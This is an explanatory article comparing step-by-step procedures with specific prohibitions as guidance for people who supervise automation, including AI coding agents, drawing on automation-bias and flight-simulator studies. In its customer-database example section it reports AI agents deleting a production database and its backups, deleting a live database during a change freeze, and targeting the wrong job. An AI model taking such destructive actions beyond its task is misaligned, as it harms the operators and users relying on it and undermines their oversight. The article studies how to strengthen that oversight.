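# Guidance for People Who Supervise Automated Systems: General Procedures or Prohibitions of Specific Errors

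## Supervising automation and the forms guidance can take

Supervising automation means watching a machine do a job, judging whether it is working properly, and stepping in when it is not. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, control-room staff supervise chemical plants and reactors, and drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. More recently, programmers and office workers have begun supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and may pause for approval before some of them. An operator is anyone who monitors an automated system and can intervene in it. A trained operator, such as an airline pilot, has training or a licence for that particular system or job, unlike an office worker who installed an AI agent last week.

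Employers, manufacturers and regulators write guidance for operators. They can set out steps to follow or forbid particular errors. Whether the choice matters depends on what work operators do and how they make mistakes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding what an automated system does. Intervening can be as small as refusing one action. Taking over is a much larger task, because the operator must do the job by hand, starting from whatever state the machine left. Operators of AI agents differ in when they oversee them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result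 afterwards. Some interviewees also set limits before the agent starts.

### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Good automation seldom fails, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who used to run the plant by hand, but has since only watched it, may be a beginner again when they have to take over, and the job then calls for more skill than usual because something is already wrong. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would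 arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find this out, but a person who has to take over in seconds has no time to do so.

An AI agent that keeps asking permission sends its operator many requests, nearly all of them harmless. This leads to approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this using a seeded failure, a fault inserted on purpose to see whether the operator catches it. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

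The exact rate may not carry over to people guarding something they care about, because the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check. Still, Bainbridge would have predicted the fall over a session. It is more surprising that testers who had hardly begun missed about five dangerous commands in six, which fatigue alone can't explain.

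### Omission, commission, bias and complacency

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it. A commission error occurs when the operator follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contradictory information. For example, a driver turns past a no-entry sign because the navigation voice said to turn.

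Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information, underlies both omission and commission errors. Suppose a traveller has stopped reading the departure board and relies on a phone app. If the app fails to report a gate change, the traveller misses it (omission). If the app shows the wrong gate, the traveller walks to it (commission). A complacent operator pays too little attention to the automation, checking it less than its reliability warrants, usually because other work is pressing. For example, a cook with three pans on the hob stops looking at the oven because the thermostat has always held its temperature.

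Over-reliance on automation can do serious harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes the British Post Office scandal among its cases. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people trusted its figures over other evidence, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Kahn and colleagues also discuss harm from a bias against automation. An operator who distrusts everything the system does will refuse good actions along with bad ones, and guidance can encourage that distrust.

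The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. It also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The wording of an instruction may still matter, because the review's conclusion treats all instructions as one class, and an instruction to be careful is very different from a ban on one act. Preventing a bias is also harder than making one kind of error rarer.

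### Six forms of guidance

A procedure is an ordered set of steps to carry out in a given situation. An error-specific prohibition is a rule that forbids one named action or omission, with or without stated exceptions. Writers on safety often confuse prohibitions with four other kinds of guidance. An error warning names and explains an error that people tend to make, but does not forbid it. A limitation list sets out the situations in which the automation is known to fail. A role statement describes what the operator remains responsible for, without listing steps or errors. A heuristic rule is a short rule of thumb for cases that no procedure fits.

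A safety rule can prohibit one narrow act in order to address a broad problem. *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993), a study for NASA, divides safety measures into those that address a specific, well-defined error, such as taking off with the control surfaces locked, and those that address a general condition, such as distraction. American aviation's "sterile cockpit" rule is meant to reduce distraction in general by forbidding crews any conversation unrelated to the flight while the aircraft is taxiing or below 10,000 feet. Wiener thought the rule largely unenforceable and knew of no statistics showing that it worked, though he reported that people in aviation generally saw it as a gain for safety.

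### One example in all six forms

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its customer database, and an employee approves or refuses each change the agent wants to make. Such an agent can do serious damage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that wiped a rental-management platform's data during a routine task, causing a 30-hour outage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists milder cases from the company's own log, including attempts to run a migration (a change to a database's structure) on a live database. In another case, an agent told to cancel a job picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it.

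Say the agent makes forty requests in a day, three of them deletions, and that five things go wrong:

- an unbacked deletion: the agent asks to delete records that exist nowhere else;
- a shared-storage deletion: a backup exists, but on the same storage volume as the live data, so that one command destroys both;
- a misdirected migration: the agent takes the live database for a test copy;
- a bulk overwrite: the agent asks to change one price, with a command that changes every price;
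- a stalled import: the agent stops loading new orders at noon and makes no request about it.

Approving any of the four bad requests would be a commission error. Overlooking the stalled import would be an omission error.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a rough baseline for the time approvals take. People who approved or refused 18 actions one by one took 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds per action. At that pace, forty requests take a little over five minutes. The extra times below are illustrative and assume that a full check takes 90 seconds, including a minute to find a backup.

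| Form | Possible wording | Catches | Misses | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | "For every request: read the command; confirm which database it changes; compare it with the task; count the records affected; find a backup on separate storage; then decide." | All four bad requests, if the operator does every step every time | Stalled import | About 55 minutes |
| Error-specific prohibition | "Do not approve a deletion unless you have seen a backup." | Unbacked deletion | The other four | About 3 minutes |
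| Error warning | "After a long run of harmless requests, people approve a harmful one out of habit." | Any bad request, while the operator still has the warning in mind | Stalled import; more and more of the rest as the day goes on | A minute to read |
| Limitation list | "The agent confuses live and test databases. It does not know where backups are." | Misdirected migration, shared-storage deletion | Whatever is not on the list | A few minutes, plus upkeep |
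| Role statement | "You answer for the data being complete and correct, whatever the agent proposes or reports." | Possibly all five | Possibly all five | Anything from nothing to hours |
| Heuristic rule | "If a request fits nothing you have been told, choose the course you can undo." | Unbacked deletion, bulk overwrite, perhaps the migration | Shared-storage deletion, stalled import | Half a minute on each odd request |

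On paper the procedure is much better. But it takes an hour of checking instead of five minutes, nearly all of it spent on requests with nothing wrong, and the result in its row depends on the operator doing the check properly every time, which is a big assumption. In his guidelines, Wiener warned against ever introducing a procedure that crews will not follow, and he noted that adding items to a checklist may make crews less likely to do it properly. Only 47.7% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues on this point said they read permission requests carefully at all, and 33.6% admitted to having grown less careful over time. If the operator performs the six-step check on the first ten requests and skims it on the other thirty, most of the day's requests are not properly checked.

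The prohibition requires effort on only three requests. It is also close to what practitioners already do. Of those respondents, 69.2% were less likely to allow a deletion than other actions, and 23.4% said they would never allow one. Its weakness is the clause after "unless". In the PocketOS case, backups existed, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that they were on the same volume as the live data, and that a single call erased everything without asking anyone to confirm. An operator applying the rule would have seen a backup and approved the deletion. The company could tighten the wording ("a backup on separate storage, from which someone has restored data this month"), but each change adds a check, and after three or four changes the prohibition has become a short procedure for deletions.

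The rule also has two drawbacks that the table omits. It blocks harmless deletions, such as clearing a temporary table that nobody would back up. Some operators will also take it as permission to approve any deletion when a backup exists, even if the agent has picked the wrong customer's records.

Prohibitions work better when the operator can tell at a glance whether they apply. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on all changes. An operator can follow the rule "Approve no change during a freeze" without having to judge anything about backups or storage. But the rule helps only if the agent stops to ask, because no form of guidance for operators can affect an action the system takes without them.

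The stalled import is a difficult case because there is no request, so a procedure or prohibition tied to requests never applies. Of the six wordings, only the role statement gives the operator a reason to check. A company could write a prohibition to cover it ("Do not end a shift without checking that today's orders have arrived"), but only if somebody had thought of that failure beforehand.

### What "better" has to mean

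Whether procedures or prohibitions work better depends on at least three things: which errors each form prevents, who is following the guidance, and what other errors it causes. A rule about deletions may prevent many mistaken deletions but no overwrites. A database administrator knows what counts as a backup, while a newcomer may accept a green tick on a screen, so the same instruction can be good guidance for a trained operator and poor guidance for anyone else. Guidance can also lead people to refuse good actions and draw their attention away from everything it leaves out. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, where operators guarding against one danger made another worse, is the standard example of how this harm can exceed the benefit.

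No published experiment appears to compare trained operators given only procedures with others given only prohibitions, on the same system and with the same failures. Even without such a test, human overseers are already expected to stay alert to automation bias under the EU AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it. The evidence has to come from laboratory work on over-reliance, process control, driving and nuclear simulators, and from accident investigations, each of which addresses a slightly different question.

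In Yan's experiment, 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group approved or refused each action. Another first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This second group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach, with no reliable saving of time (129 seconds against 142). The rules people chose help explain the weaker result. Only 16 of the 140 were "never", and these stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered. Another 114 were "ask", which sent 199 overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Software enforced the "never" rules, so their success is not evidence that a person would obey a ban under pressure. The experiment does suggest that people seldom choose prohibitions on their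 own, and that a company wanting one will probably have to write it for them.

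## Why procedures or prohibitions might work better: the theory

Without a direct test comparing procedures with prohibitions, most of the reasons for preferring one over the other come from a related debate in safety research about how tightly rules should specify what people do.

### Goals, decisions and actions

In 1998 Hale and Swuste classified safety rules by how much discretion they leave the person following them. Hale, Borys and Adams restate the classification with examples in *Safety regulation*. A goal rule, such as "drive safely", sets an outcome and leaves the means open. A process rule prescribes how to reach a decision but not the decision itself, for example by requiring people to assess the risks before starting any new task and control the ones they find. An action rule specifies the behaviour, for example by requiring everyone on a building site to wear an approved hard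 hat.

Most error-specific prohibitions are action rules, such as "Do not approve a deletion unless you have seen a backup" in the customer-database example. The steps in most procedures are action rules too. The six-step check comes closer to a process rule, because it specifies what the employee must look at but leaves the decision open. An argument for flexible rules over rigid ones therefore doesn't necessarily support prohibitions.

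A required step restricts people more than a ban on doing something, because it rules out every alternative to that step, while the ban rules out only one act. A ban on omitting something, however, amounts to a one-step procedure, since an operator who must not end a shift without checking the day's orders has to check them.

Hale and colleagues say that when an authority writes its rules as action rules, it tends to need more of them to cover the same ground, each has more exceptions, and obeying one is dangerous in some circumstances. The rule book also tends to grow, because after an accident in which nobody broke a rule, regulators often add one banning whatever the people involved did. These drawbacks count against a long list of bans as much as against a long procedure. But an inspector can check compliance with action rules without waiting for an accident, and someone who could not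 work out a safe course alone can still follow a simple rule that fits the situation. These are postulates drawn from earlier studies of workplace rules, not experimental results.

### Rules from above and rules from experience

*Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) draws on research since 1986 to contrast two views of workplace rules. On the top-down view, rules are fixed limits that an organisation imposes on its operators, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. On the bottom-up view, operators are the experts. They build rules from experience, and much of their competence lies in adapting those rules to different situations.

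Each view has drawbacks, which *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) tabulates from Hale and Borys's review. Top-down rules are easy for novices to follow and make violations easy to spot, but managers who hold this view answer each exception with another rule and blame people for every departure. Bottom-up rules use what experienced people know, but much of that knowledge is unwritten, so newcomers struggle to learn it and outsiders can't easily tell a skilled departure from a careless one.

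A prohibition that management writes is a top-down rule, but it may still suit experts. In *The fog of work*, Hartley, Dainty and colleagues include among the uses of the top-down approach "golden rules" that nobody may break because the consequences would be extreme. They describe the bottom-up approach as accepting a range of behaviour within permissible boundaries. Together, these suggest a workable division in which management forbids a handful of catastrophic acts and trained people use their judgement about everything else.

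Some workplaces already use something like this mixture. Hartley and colleagues studied healthcare, construction and logistics, holding thirty interviews or focus groups in each industry and having an ethnographer spend 25 days in each organisation. Workers combined formal rules with experience and what colleagues had taught them, and top-down rules were more common where the working environment was more controlled. The study did not measure which mixture was safer. Hale and Borys also wanted to combine the two views, by having the people who follow the rules help write them and keep revising them with their supervisors. They proposed testing this scheme in the field.

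### A path or a boundary

The most influential argument for setting limits rather than prescribing steps comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied the reliability of nuclear equipment and later the people who ran it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that people almost never follow instructions exactly. Instructions are written for one task at a time, but workers have several under way and face local conditions that the writer could not foresee. Following every rule exactly can disrupt work so much that civil servants use it as a form of strike.

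Pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday practice towards the point where people lose control of the process. A hazardous plant has several layers of protection, so weakening one has no immediate visible effect, and no one person can see how little margin remains. Rasmussen therefore wanted organisations to stop fighting every deviation from a planned path. He wanted them to concentrate on "making the boundaries explicit and known" and to let people learn to cope near them.

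Kim Vicente, an engineer who developed Rasmussen's ideas, distinguished instructions, which lay down a path, from constraints, which mark limits. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011), a review of this tradition, defines constraints as limits that people must respect for a system to perform effectively, and stresses that many courses of action remain open within them. Suppose a walker is crossing a hill in fog. Directions such as "follow the wall, then turn left at the gate" fail if someone has moved the gate. A map showing the cliffs helps wherever the walker ends up, although it takes more skill to use.

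A prohibition marks only part of Rasmussen's boundary. The boundary itself is a fact about the system, such as the loading at which a ship becomes unstable, while a prohibition is a rule that someone has written based on that fact, usually with a safety margin added. Rasmussen distrusted large margins because he expected them to erode under pressure, and he thought that working close to a known boundary might be safer. His theory therefore gives much more support to bans that are set close to the real danger, for reasons operators understand, than to broad bans that people can break every day without harm.

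The experiments in this tradition also don't settle whether procedures or prohibitions work better. Naikar reports that operators in controlled experiments performed better with displays designed to show them the constraints of their system, but a display that shows how close a limit is gives far more information than a rule against crossing it.

### The case for prohibitions with trained operators

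Trained operators already know most of the steps in a procedure. Ockerman and Pritchett (2000), in *A Review and Reappraisal of Task Guidance*, distinguish following a procedure in lock-step from using it as loose guidance. Lock-step suits people who are unfamiliar with a task. Guidance can be less detailed, and suits people who know the task and can safely vary how they do it. They cite research in which nuclear operators, as well as carrying out their procedures, assessed the situation, judged whether the procedure fitted it, and prepared for later steps.

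A stronger claim is that detailed help can make experienced people do worse. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Around 2000, Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues showed it in experiments with trade apprentices learning about electrical circuits. Beginners learned more from a diagram with explanations built into it. After further training, apprentices did better with the diagram alone. The usual account is that people who already understand the material still use attention to read the explanations and reconcile them with what they know.

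The evidence for expertise reversal is good, but it concerns learning. In a control room or cockpit, a procedure mainly keeps a skilled person from forgetting something. Every airline pilot knows how to lower the landing gear, but it is still on the checklist because interruptions can make people skip steps or lose their place, as studies cited by Ockerman and Pritchett have found. Expertise reversal is a reason to leave explanations out of an expert's procedure, but a weak reason to remove the procedure itself.

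A better argument for prohibitions is that events can outrun the steps of a procedure. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, gives the example of an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 after smoke appeared in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. Dekker argues that the checklists no longer fit what was happening to the aircraft. A crew who knew only what they must not do would at least have had no sequence to finish. The case supports this argument less than it seems to, though, because Canada's accident investigators later concluded that the crew could not have landed at Halifax in time.

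Naming an error may also help by directing attention to it. In an older experiment that Ockerman and Pritchett describe, electronics inspectors did better when they had information about a component's likely faults. That information was closer to a limitation list than to a ban, and it concerned faults in the product, not mistakes by the inspector. Still, if people find more of what they expect, a rule that names a mistake could make operators more likely to recognise it.

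Several writers have argued for limits with freedom inside them, though they mean slightly different things. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues recommend "freedom-in-a-frame" for military staff. They interviewed 12 of the 55 members of a Dutch air force flight squadron and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety and productivity conflicted. Staff developed an unofficial routine in 22 of these situations, and in nine cases they kept it within the unit. One routine replaced the paperwork for requesting training terrain, which took at least two weeks, with a single page. The researchers chose this squadron because they expected it to be good at improvising, and they rated the improvements themselves, so the study is better evidence that experts adapt than that their adaptations are safe. Freedom-in-a-frame is less strict than a ban, since staff may knowingly depart from a rule if they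 explain why and review the decision afterwards.

Le Bris, Madrid and Martin propose "meta rules" for decision-makers facing unexpected and possibly irreversible events. They define meta rules as "conditions to respect to maintain the integrity of the organization" and suggest that thinking in such terms limits information overload. A meta rule could forbid or require something. Neither they nor Rasmussen recommends replacing procedures with a list of forbidden errors, and nobody seems to have argued for doing so for people who oversee AI.

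### Where a procedure is hard to beat

When the right response is known and time is short, a procedure has an advantage over a list of prohibitions because it tells people what to do. Ockerman and Pritchett give the example of restarting the engine of a Cessna 172, a small aeroplane. The procedure covers the most likely causes and starts with the actions that need a warm engine and take longest to work. The pilot can follow it without reasoning about the engine, which leaves some attention for flying the aircraft and finding somewhere to land.

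Watching for faults is different from restarting an engine. Ockerman and Pritchett point out that an inspection procedure can never cover every possible fault, so it lists the most important checks and relies on the inspector to notice the rest. Supervising automation is mostly this kind of work until something fails, when it may become more like restarting an engine. The better form of guidance may therefore change during an incident, from prohibitions while the operator is deciding whether to trust the machine to steps once the operator has taken over and the fault has a known remedy.

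### The case against prohibitions

Every ban, like the one for the stalled import, requires somebody to have foreseen the error. In the late 1960s Rasmussen analysed 29 nuclear cases and 100 in air transport. As Naikar recounts, human error accounted for about three quarters of these accidents, and the errors arose in unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. Nobody could therefore have written the right procedure or prohibition beforehand. In nearly all the cases, though, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system, which favours better information over either form of rule.

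Past accidents are the easiest source of bans, but they aren't representative of the work. Ashraf (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, argues that people who focus on known failures often overlook the adaptations that keep normal operations going. A company that bans every act found in an accident report may ban something its best operators do safely every week. Formal error analysis can identify errors that haven't appeared in past accidents, but someone still has to decide which errors deserve a rule, and Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) found surprisingly little literature on how to do that.

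A ban can also apply to a situation that its writer never considered. Dekker cites the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949, in which, by his account, the firefighters who died were the ones who followed an order to carry their tools everywhere. The order in effect banned them from dropping their tools, which would have let them run faster. The Dutch squadron faced a milder version of this problem. Its crews may not take off from civil airports after sunset, but they divert to those airports in an emergency.

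Making exceptions for experts does not remove the problem. Dekker describes a double bind in which managers may blame operators either for failing to adapt a rule when they should or for adapting it badly. Heavier pressure to comply makes people wait for more evidence before they depart from a rule, which can be fatal in an emergency. Dekker was writing about procedures, but the reasoning fits prohibitions at least as well. Breaking an explicit prohibition is harder to explain as an oversight than skipping a step, so people have more reason to hesitate before doing it.

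Bans can also contradict each other. Suppose the company with the customer database adds a second rule, "Do not let a customer's request for erasure pass its legal deadline." On the last day, the agent asks to delete a record that has no backup. The employee breaks the first rule by approving the request and the second by refusing it. A good procedure would specify which duty takes priority. Hale and colleagues note that government agencies' regulations conflict most often when they are detailed, and a long list of narrow bans is very detailed guidance.

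A heuristic rule could fill some of these gaps. In *Developing Effective Rule-Based Training Using the Cognitive Work Analysis Framework*, Robinson identified a need for rules that operators can use in unexpected situations, so that they have less to work out at the time. Two experiments supported the resulting teaching materials, but these covered algebra software and a programming language, so it is still unclear whether such rules would help an operator in an emergency.

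### Can "do not" bring on the error?

Another objection is that wording a rule as a prohibition puts the forbidden act in people's heads, and they may then do it. In 1994 the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed a mechanism for this, called ironic process theory. According to the theory, a person trying to avoid a thought or an act deliberately attends to something else, while an automatic process keeps checking for the unwanted thing. Because the deliberate effort needs far more mental capacity than the checking, it weakens when the person is busy or under stress, while the checking continues. The forbidden thing then comes to mind more readily than if nobody had mentioned it.

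The evidence that trying to avoid something can backfire is fairly good for thoughts. People tend to have a thought more often after trying to suppress it, and a 2020 meta-analysis by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis found that the thought also intrudes during suppression when people have a second task. For actions, the results conflict. Wegner and colleagues told people not to putt a golf ball past a target, and those who were also holding a number in memory tended to overshoot. Other researchers have found that golfers warned against leaving the ball short overcorrected and hit it too far.

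None of this work involved deciding whether to approve an AI agent's request or override an autopilot. Such decisions usually allow at least a moment's thought, unlike the last few centimetres of a putt, so any ironic effect on them is probably small. It would matter most under heavy workload, when operators most need their rules to work. An easy precaution is to word bans positively, which is possible for most bans without changing their content. For example, "Approve a deletion only after seeing a backup" forbids exactly what the original wording forbids. If ironic effects do occur in these decisions, the company can reword the ban without dropping it.

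### Five predictions

The arguments above lead to predictions that the missing head-to-head experiment, with a few extra groups, could refute.

1. Prohibitions reduce the errors they name and leave other errors unchanged. If unnamed errors also fall, a ban is working as a general warning. If they rise, it is drawing attention away from everything it omits.
2. Compared with procedures, prohibitions do better with trained operators than with untrained ones. The argument from expertise fails if procedures have the same advantage, or disadvantage, in both groups.
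3. When a failure fits none of the guidance, trained operators who have only prohibitions recover more often than those who have only procedures. Equal recovery rates would mean that the freedom a boundary leaves has no practical value in the cases that are supposed to justify it.
4. When the safe action breaks a prohibition, operators take it later than colleagues who never received the rule, and later still if their employer punishes violations. If trained operators depart from the rule just as promptly, Dekker's worry does not extend to bans.
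5. Under heavy workload, operators who read "do not do this" commit the error more often than operators who read the same rule in positive wording. If the rates are equal, ironic effects are no reason to avoid prohibitions.

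## Experiments on over-reliance: "always verify" against naming the errors

The closest study to the missing experiment used students and a simple flight simulator. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, gave all the students the same unreliable automated aid but varied what she told them about it. She told some that they must check all of the aid's directions. She told others the same thing and also explained the errors people make with such aids.

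### How people do without special guidance

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka first measured how much people rely on an aid of this kind. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and followed their aircraft across a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker, they had to press a particular button. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could miss an event or give a wrong instruction, and that the gauges and map were always right. They could catch any mistake by glancing at another part of the same screen.

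The aid missed six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid overlooked 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it overlooked 0.18. On six other events the aid gave the wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. Almost a quarter of them followed all six. Over the whole session, though, students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it (about 89 against 84), so guidance that simply discouraged people from using the aid would have made their overall performance worse.

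These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A general warning that the system can make mistakes would have given them no new information. Students who made more commission errors also tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task (correlation 0.66), although they answered that question afterwards and may have been explaining their own behaviour. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on AI hiring tools, cites earlier flight-simulator research in which holding people responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced automation bias.

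### Three instructions

For the next experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students, who flew as 48 solo pilots and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Every crew had the aid, which again missed six events and gave six wrong orders. Each crew heard one of three instructions.

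| What the crew heard | Form of guidance | Mean commission errors (out of 6) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid's orders against the gauges and map | Permission only | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| You must check every order | One-step procedure | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| You must check every order; people over-rely on such aids and make omission and commission errors, which you can avoid as follows | One-step procedure plus error warning | 2.59 | 1.72 |

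Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every order. Neither this prompt nor having a second person detectably affected either kind of error. The instructions did not change the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

An abstract for a 1998 conference reported a fall in omission errors. In Skitka's two fuller accounts, however, the NASA report and the journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), commission errors fell and omission errors did not change. The NASA report also sets out the analysis, so the conference abstract is almost certainly wrong.

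The crews warned about the two errors had the same duty to check as the "must check" crews, so comparing the two groups shows what an error warning adds to a procedure. The experiment can't show what a warning does on its own, because every warned crew also had to check.

No crew received an explicit prohibition either, though "you must check every order" amounts to a ban on acting without checking. If the instruction had little effect, that suggests a ban covering every order the aid gives would also have little effect. A ban on a few dangerous acts would require much less of people and might work better, but Skitka did not test one.

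### Do the figures support the result?

Skitka reports F = 12.80 for the effect of the instructions on commission errors. F is the variation between groups divided by the variation among crews within a group. If the instructions made no difference, an F this large would turn up about once in 50,000 experiments.

The report's own means and standard deviations give a much smaller value. With 96 crews, about 32 heard each instruction, and the overall average was 3.25 errors. The calculation is then:

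- between groups: 32 × [(3.84 − 3.25)² + (3.31 − 3.25)² + (2.59 − 3.25)²] ÷ 2 ≈ 12.6
- within groups: (1.61² + 2.12² + 1.72²) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.35
- F ≈ 12.6 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 3.8

An F of 3.8 is still statistically significant, since a value at least that large would occur only about 3% of the time if the instructions made no difference. So the instructions probably did matter, but the evidence is far weaker than the printed figure suggests. To produce 12.80, crews with the same instruction would have to differ from one another only about half as much as the printed standard deviations show. The prompt, the crew size and the order of the flights could in principle explain some of that variation, but they would have to explain about three quarters of it, and Skitka found no significant effect of any of them. The printed 12.80 is close to the between-groups figure, 12.6, so somebody may have copied the wrong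 number from a results table. That is only a guess, and the journal abstract gives no statistics that could confirm it.

The gap between the crews who had to check and those who were also warned about the errors is even less certain. It is 0.72 errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.6, so it could easily be zero. Skitka reported that the warned crews did better than both other groups on Tukey tests, which compare each pair of groups while allowing for the number of comparisons. But on the printed figures, a gap has to reach about 1.1 errors to pass such a test, and only the gap of 1.25 between the warned crews and those merely permitted to check is that large.

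Crews who were told they had to check, and told what goes wrong, still did better than crews who were told they could check. By the best single estimate, the explanation supplied a little over half of the improvement, but a repeat would need roughly a hundred crews per group to have a good chance of confirming a gap that size. Skitka was ready to act on the result, and in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) she suggested using training to point out potential errors as the most immediate step. This is sensible advice even on the weaker figures, since an explanation takes a few minutes, but it can't be relied on, because the warned crews still followed 43% of the wrong orders.

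The warning had no effect on omission errors, although it named them as plainly as commission errors and told students to keep monitoring when the aid was silent. One likely reason is that nothing appears on the screen when the aid misses an event, whereas a wrong order does appear and can remind people to check it. To catch a missed event, students had to scan the gauges throughout the flight, with one hand on a joystick. The stalled import in the customer-database example poses the same problem. If this explanation is right, the first of the five predictions needs a condition: naming an error reduces it only when the operator has a recognisable moment to act.

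### Why an order to check does so little

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have looked more closely at what people do when they check. Their participants supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system that is mostly automated. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an automated aid offers a diagnosis, which the participant can accept or inspect the evidence for first. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs appear only after a mouse click and disappear after ten seconds, so the researchers know what each person opened.

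In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used this simulation with 88 engineering students. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test before continuing, so they knew the system better than Skitka's students knew theirs. The researchers warned them all that the aid was imperfect and told them to always cross-check its diagnosis before confirming it. Most of them did, and over two hours of correct diagnoses, even students who had never seen the aid fail opened 92% of the evidence they needed.

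When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 11 of the 88 students accepted it. Six had skipped some of the evidence, while the other five had opened all of it. The researchers then stopped the program and asked the students what they had looked at and what it showed. Four of the five seem to have gone through the evidence without taking it in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". The fifth apparently noticed that the evidence contradicted the aid but accepted its diagnosis anyway.

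As with the logs that Bainbridge described, an operator can appear to follow an instruction to verify without verifying anything, and a manager who counted clicks would not have caught those four students. Four people out of 88 is very little evidence, but it suggests that a checking step should make the operator use what is on the screen, for example by naming the reading that confirms the diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned the students only after the final failure, so the experiment does not show whether having to answer such a question every time would have helped.

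### Hearing about failures and meeting them

Half of the 88 students had already seen one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 (4.5%) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 (20.4%) who had only the warning. It made no reliable difference whether the aid had been right five or twenty times in a row beforehand. This is mildly surprising because in the Claude Code test, refusals of a dangerous command fell steeply as harmless requests accumulated. However, twenty diagnoses in two hours is a much slower pace than fifty requests in one coding session.

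An earlier experiment shows how specific this effect is. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on a version of the same simulation and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. They told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check the system. For half the students, the aid then failed to announce two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them after each practice run how well they had detected the faults. The rest practised with an aid that worked perfectly.

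In the 100-minute main session, the aid announced the first nine faults and stayed silent on the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had met a silent failure during practice. On the thirteenth fault, when the aid was silent again, the rates were 22.2% and 18.2%. Experiencing one real failure had helped the warned students more than the warning had. The groups were small, and 80% probably means eight people out of ten, but a gap as large as the one on the tenth fault is hard to attribute to chance.

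For the fourteenth and last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. The students who had met silent failures in practice did no better than the others. They had learned that the alarm might not sound, but had concluded nothing about whether the diagnoses were correct. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the opposite pattern. In that experiment, wrong diagnoses during practice made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

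Experience of a failure is therefore about as narrow as an error-specific prohibition, and somebody has to choose which failures to include in training, just as they would have to choose which acts to ban. But unlike any instruction in Skitka's experiment, practice with silent failures reduced omission errors, at least until the other students had experienced one too. While nothing seemed to be wrong, students who had experienced silent failures looked up information about 19 times a minute, against 14 for the others. This was the continuous scanning that Skitka's warned crews had been told about but apparently had not done.

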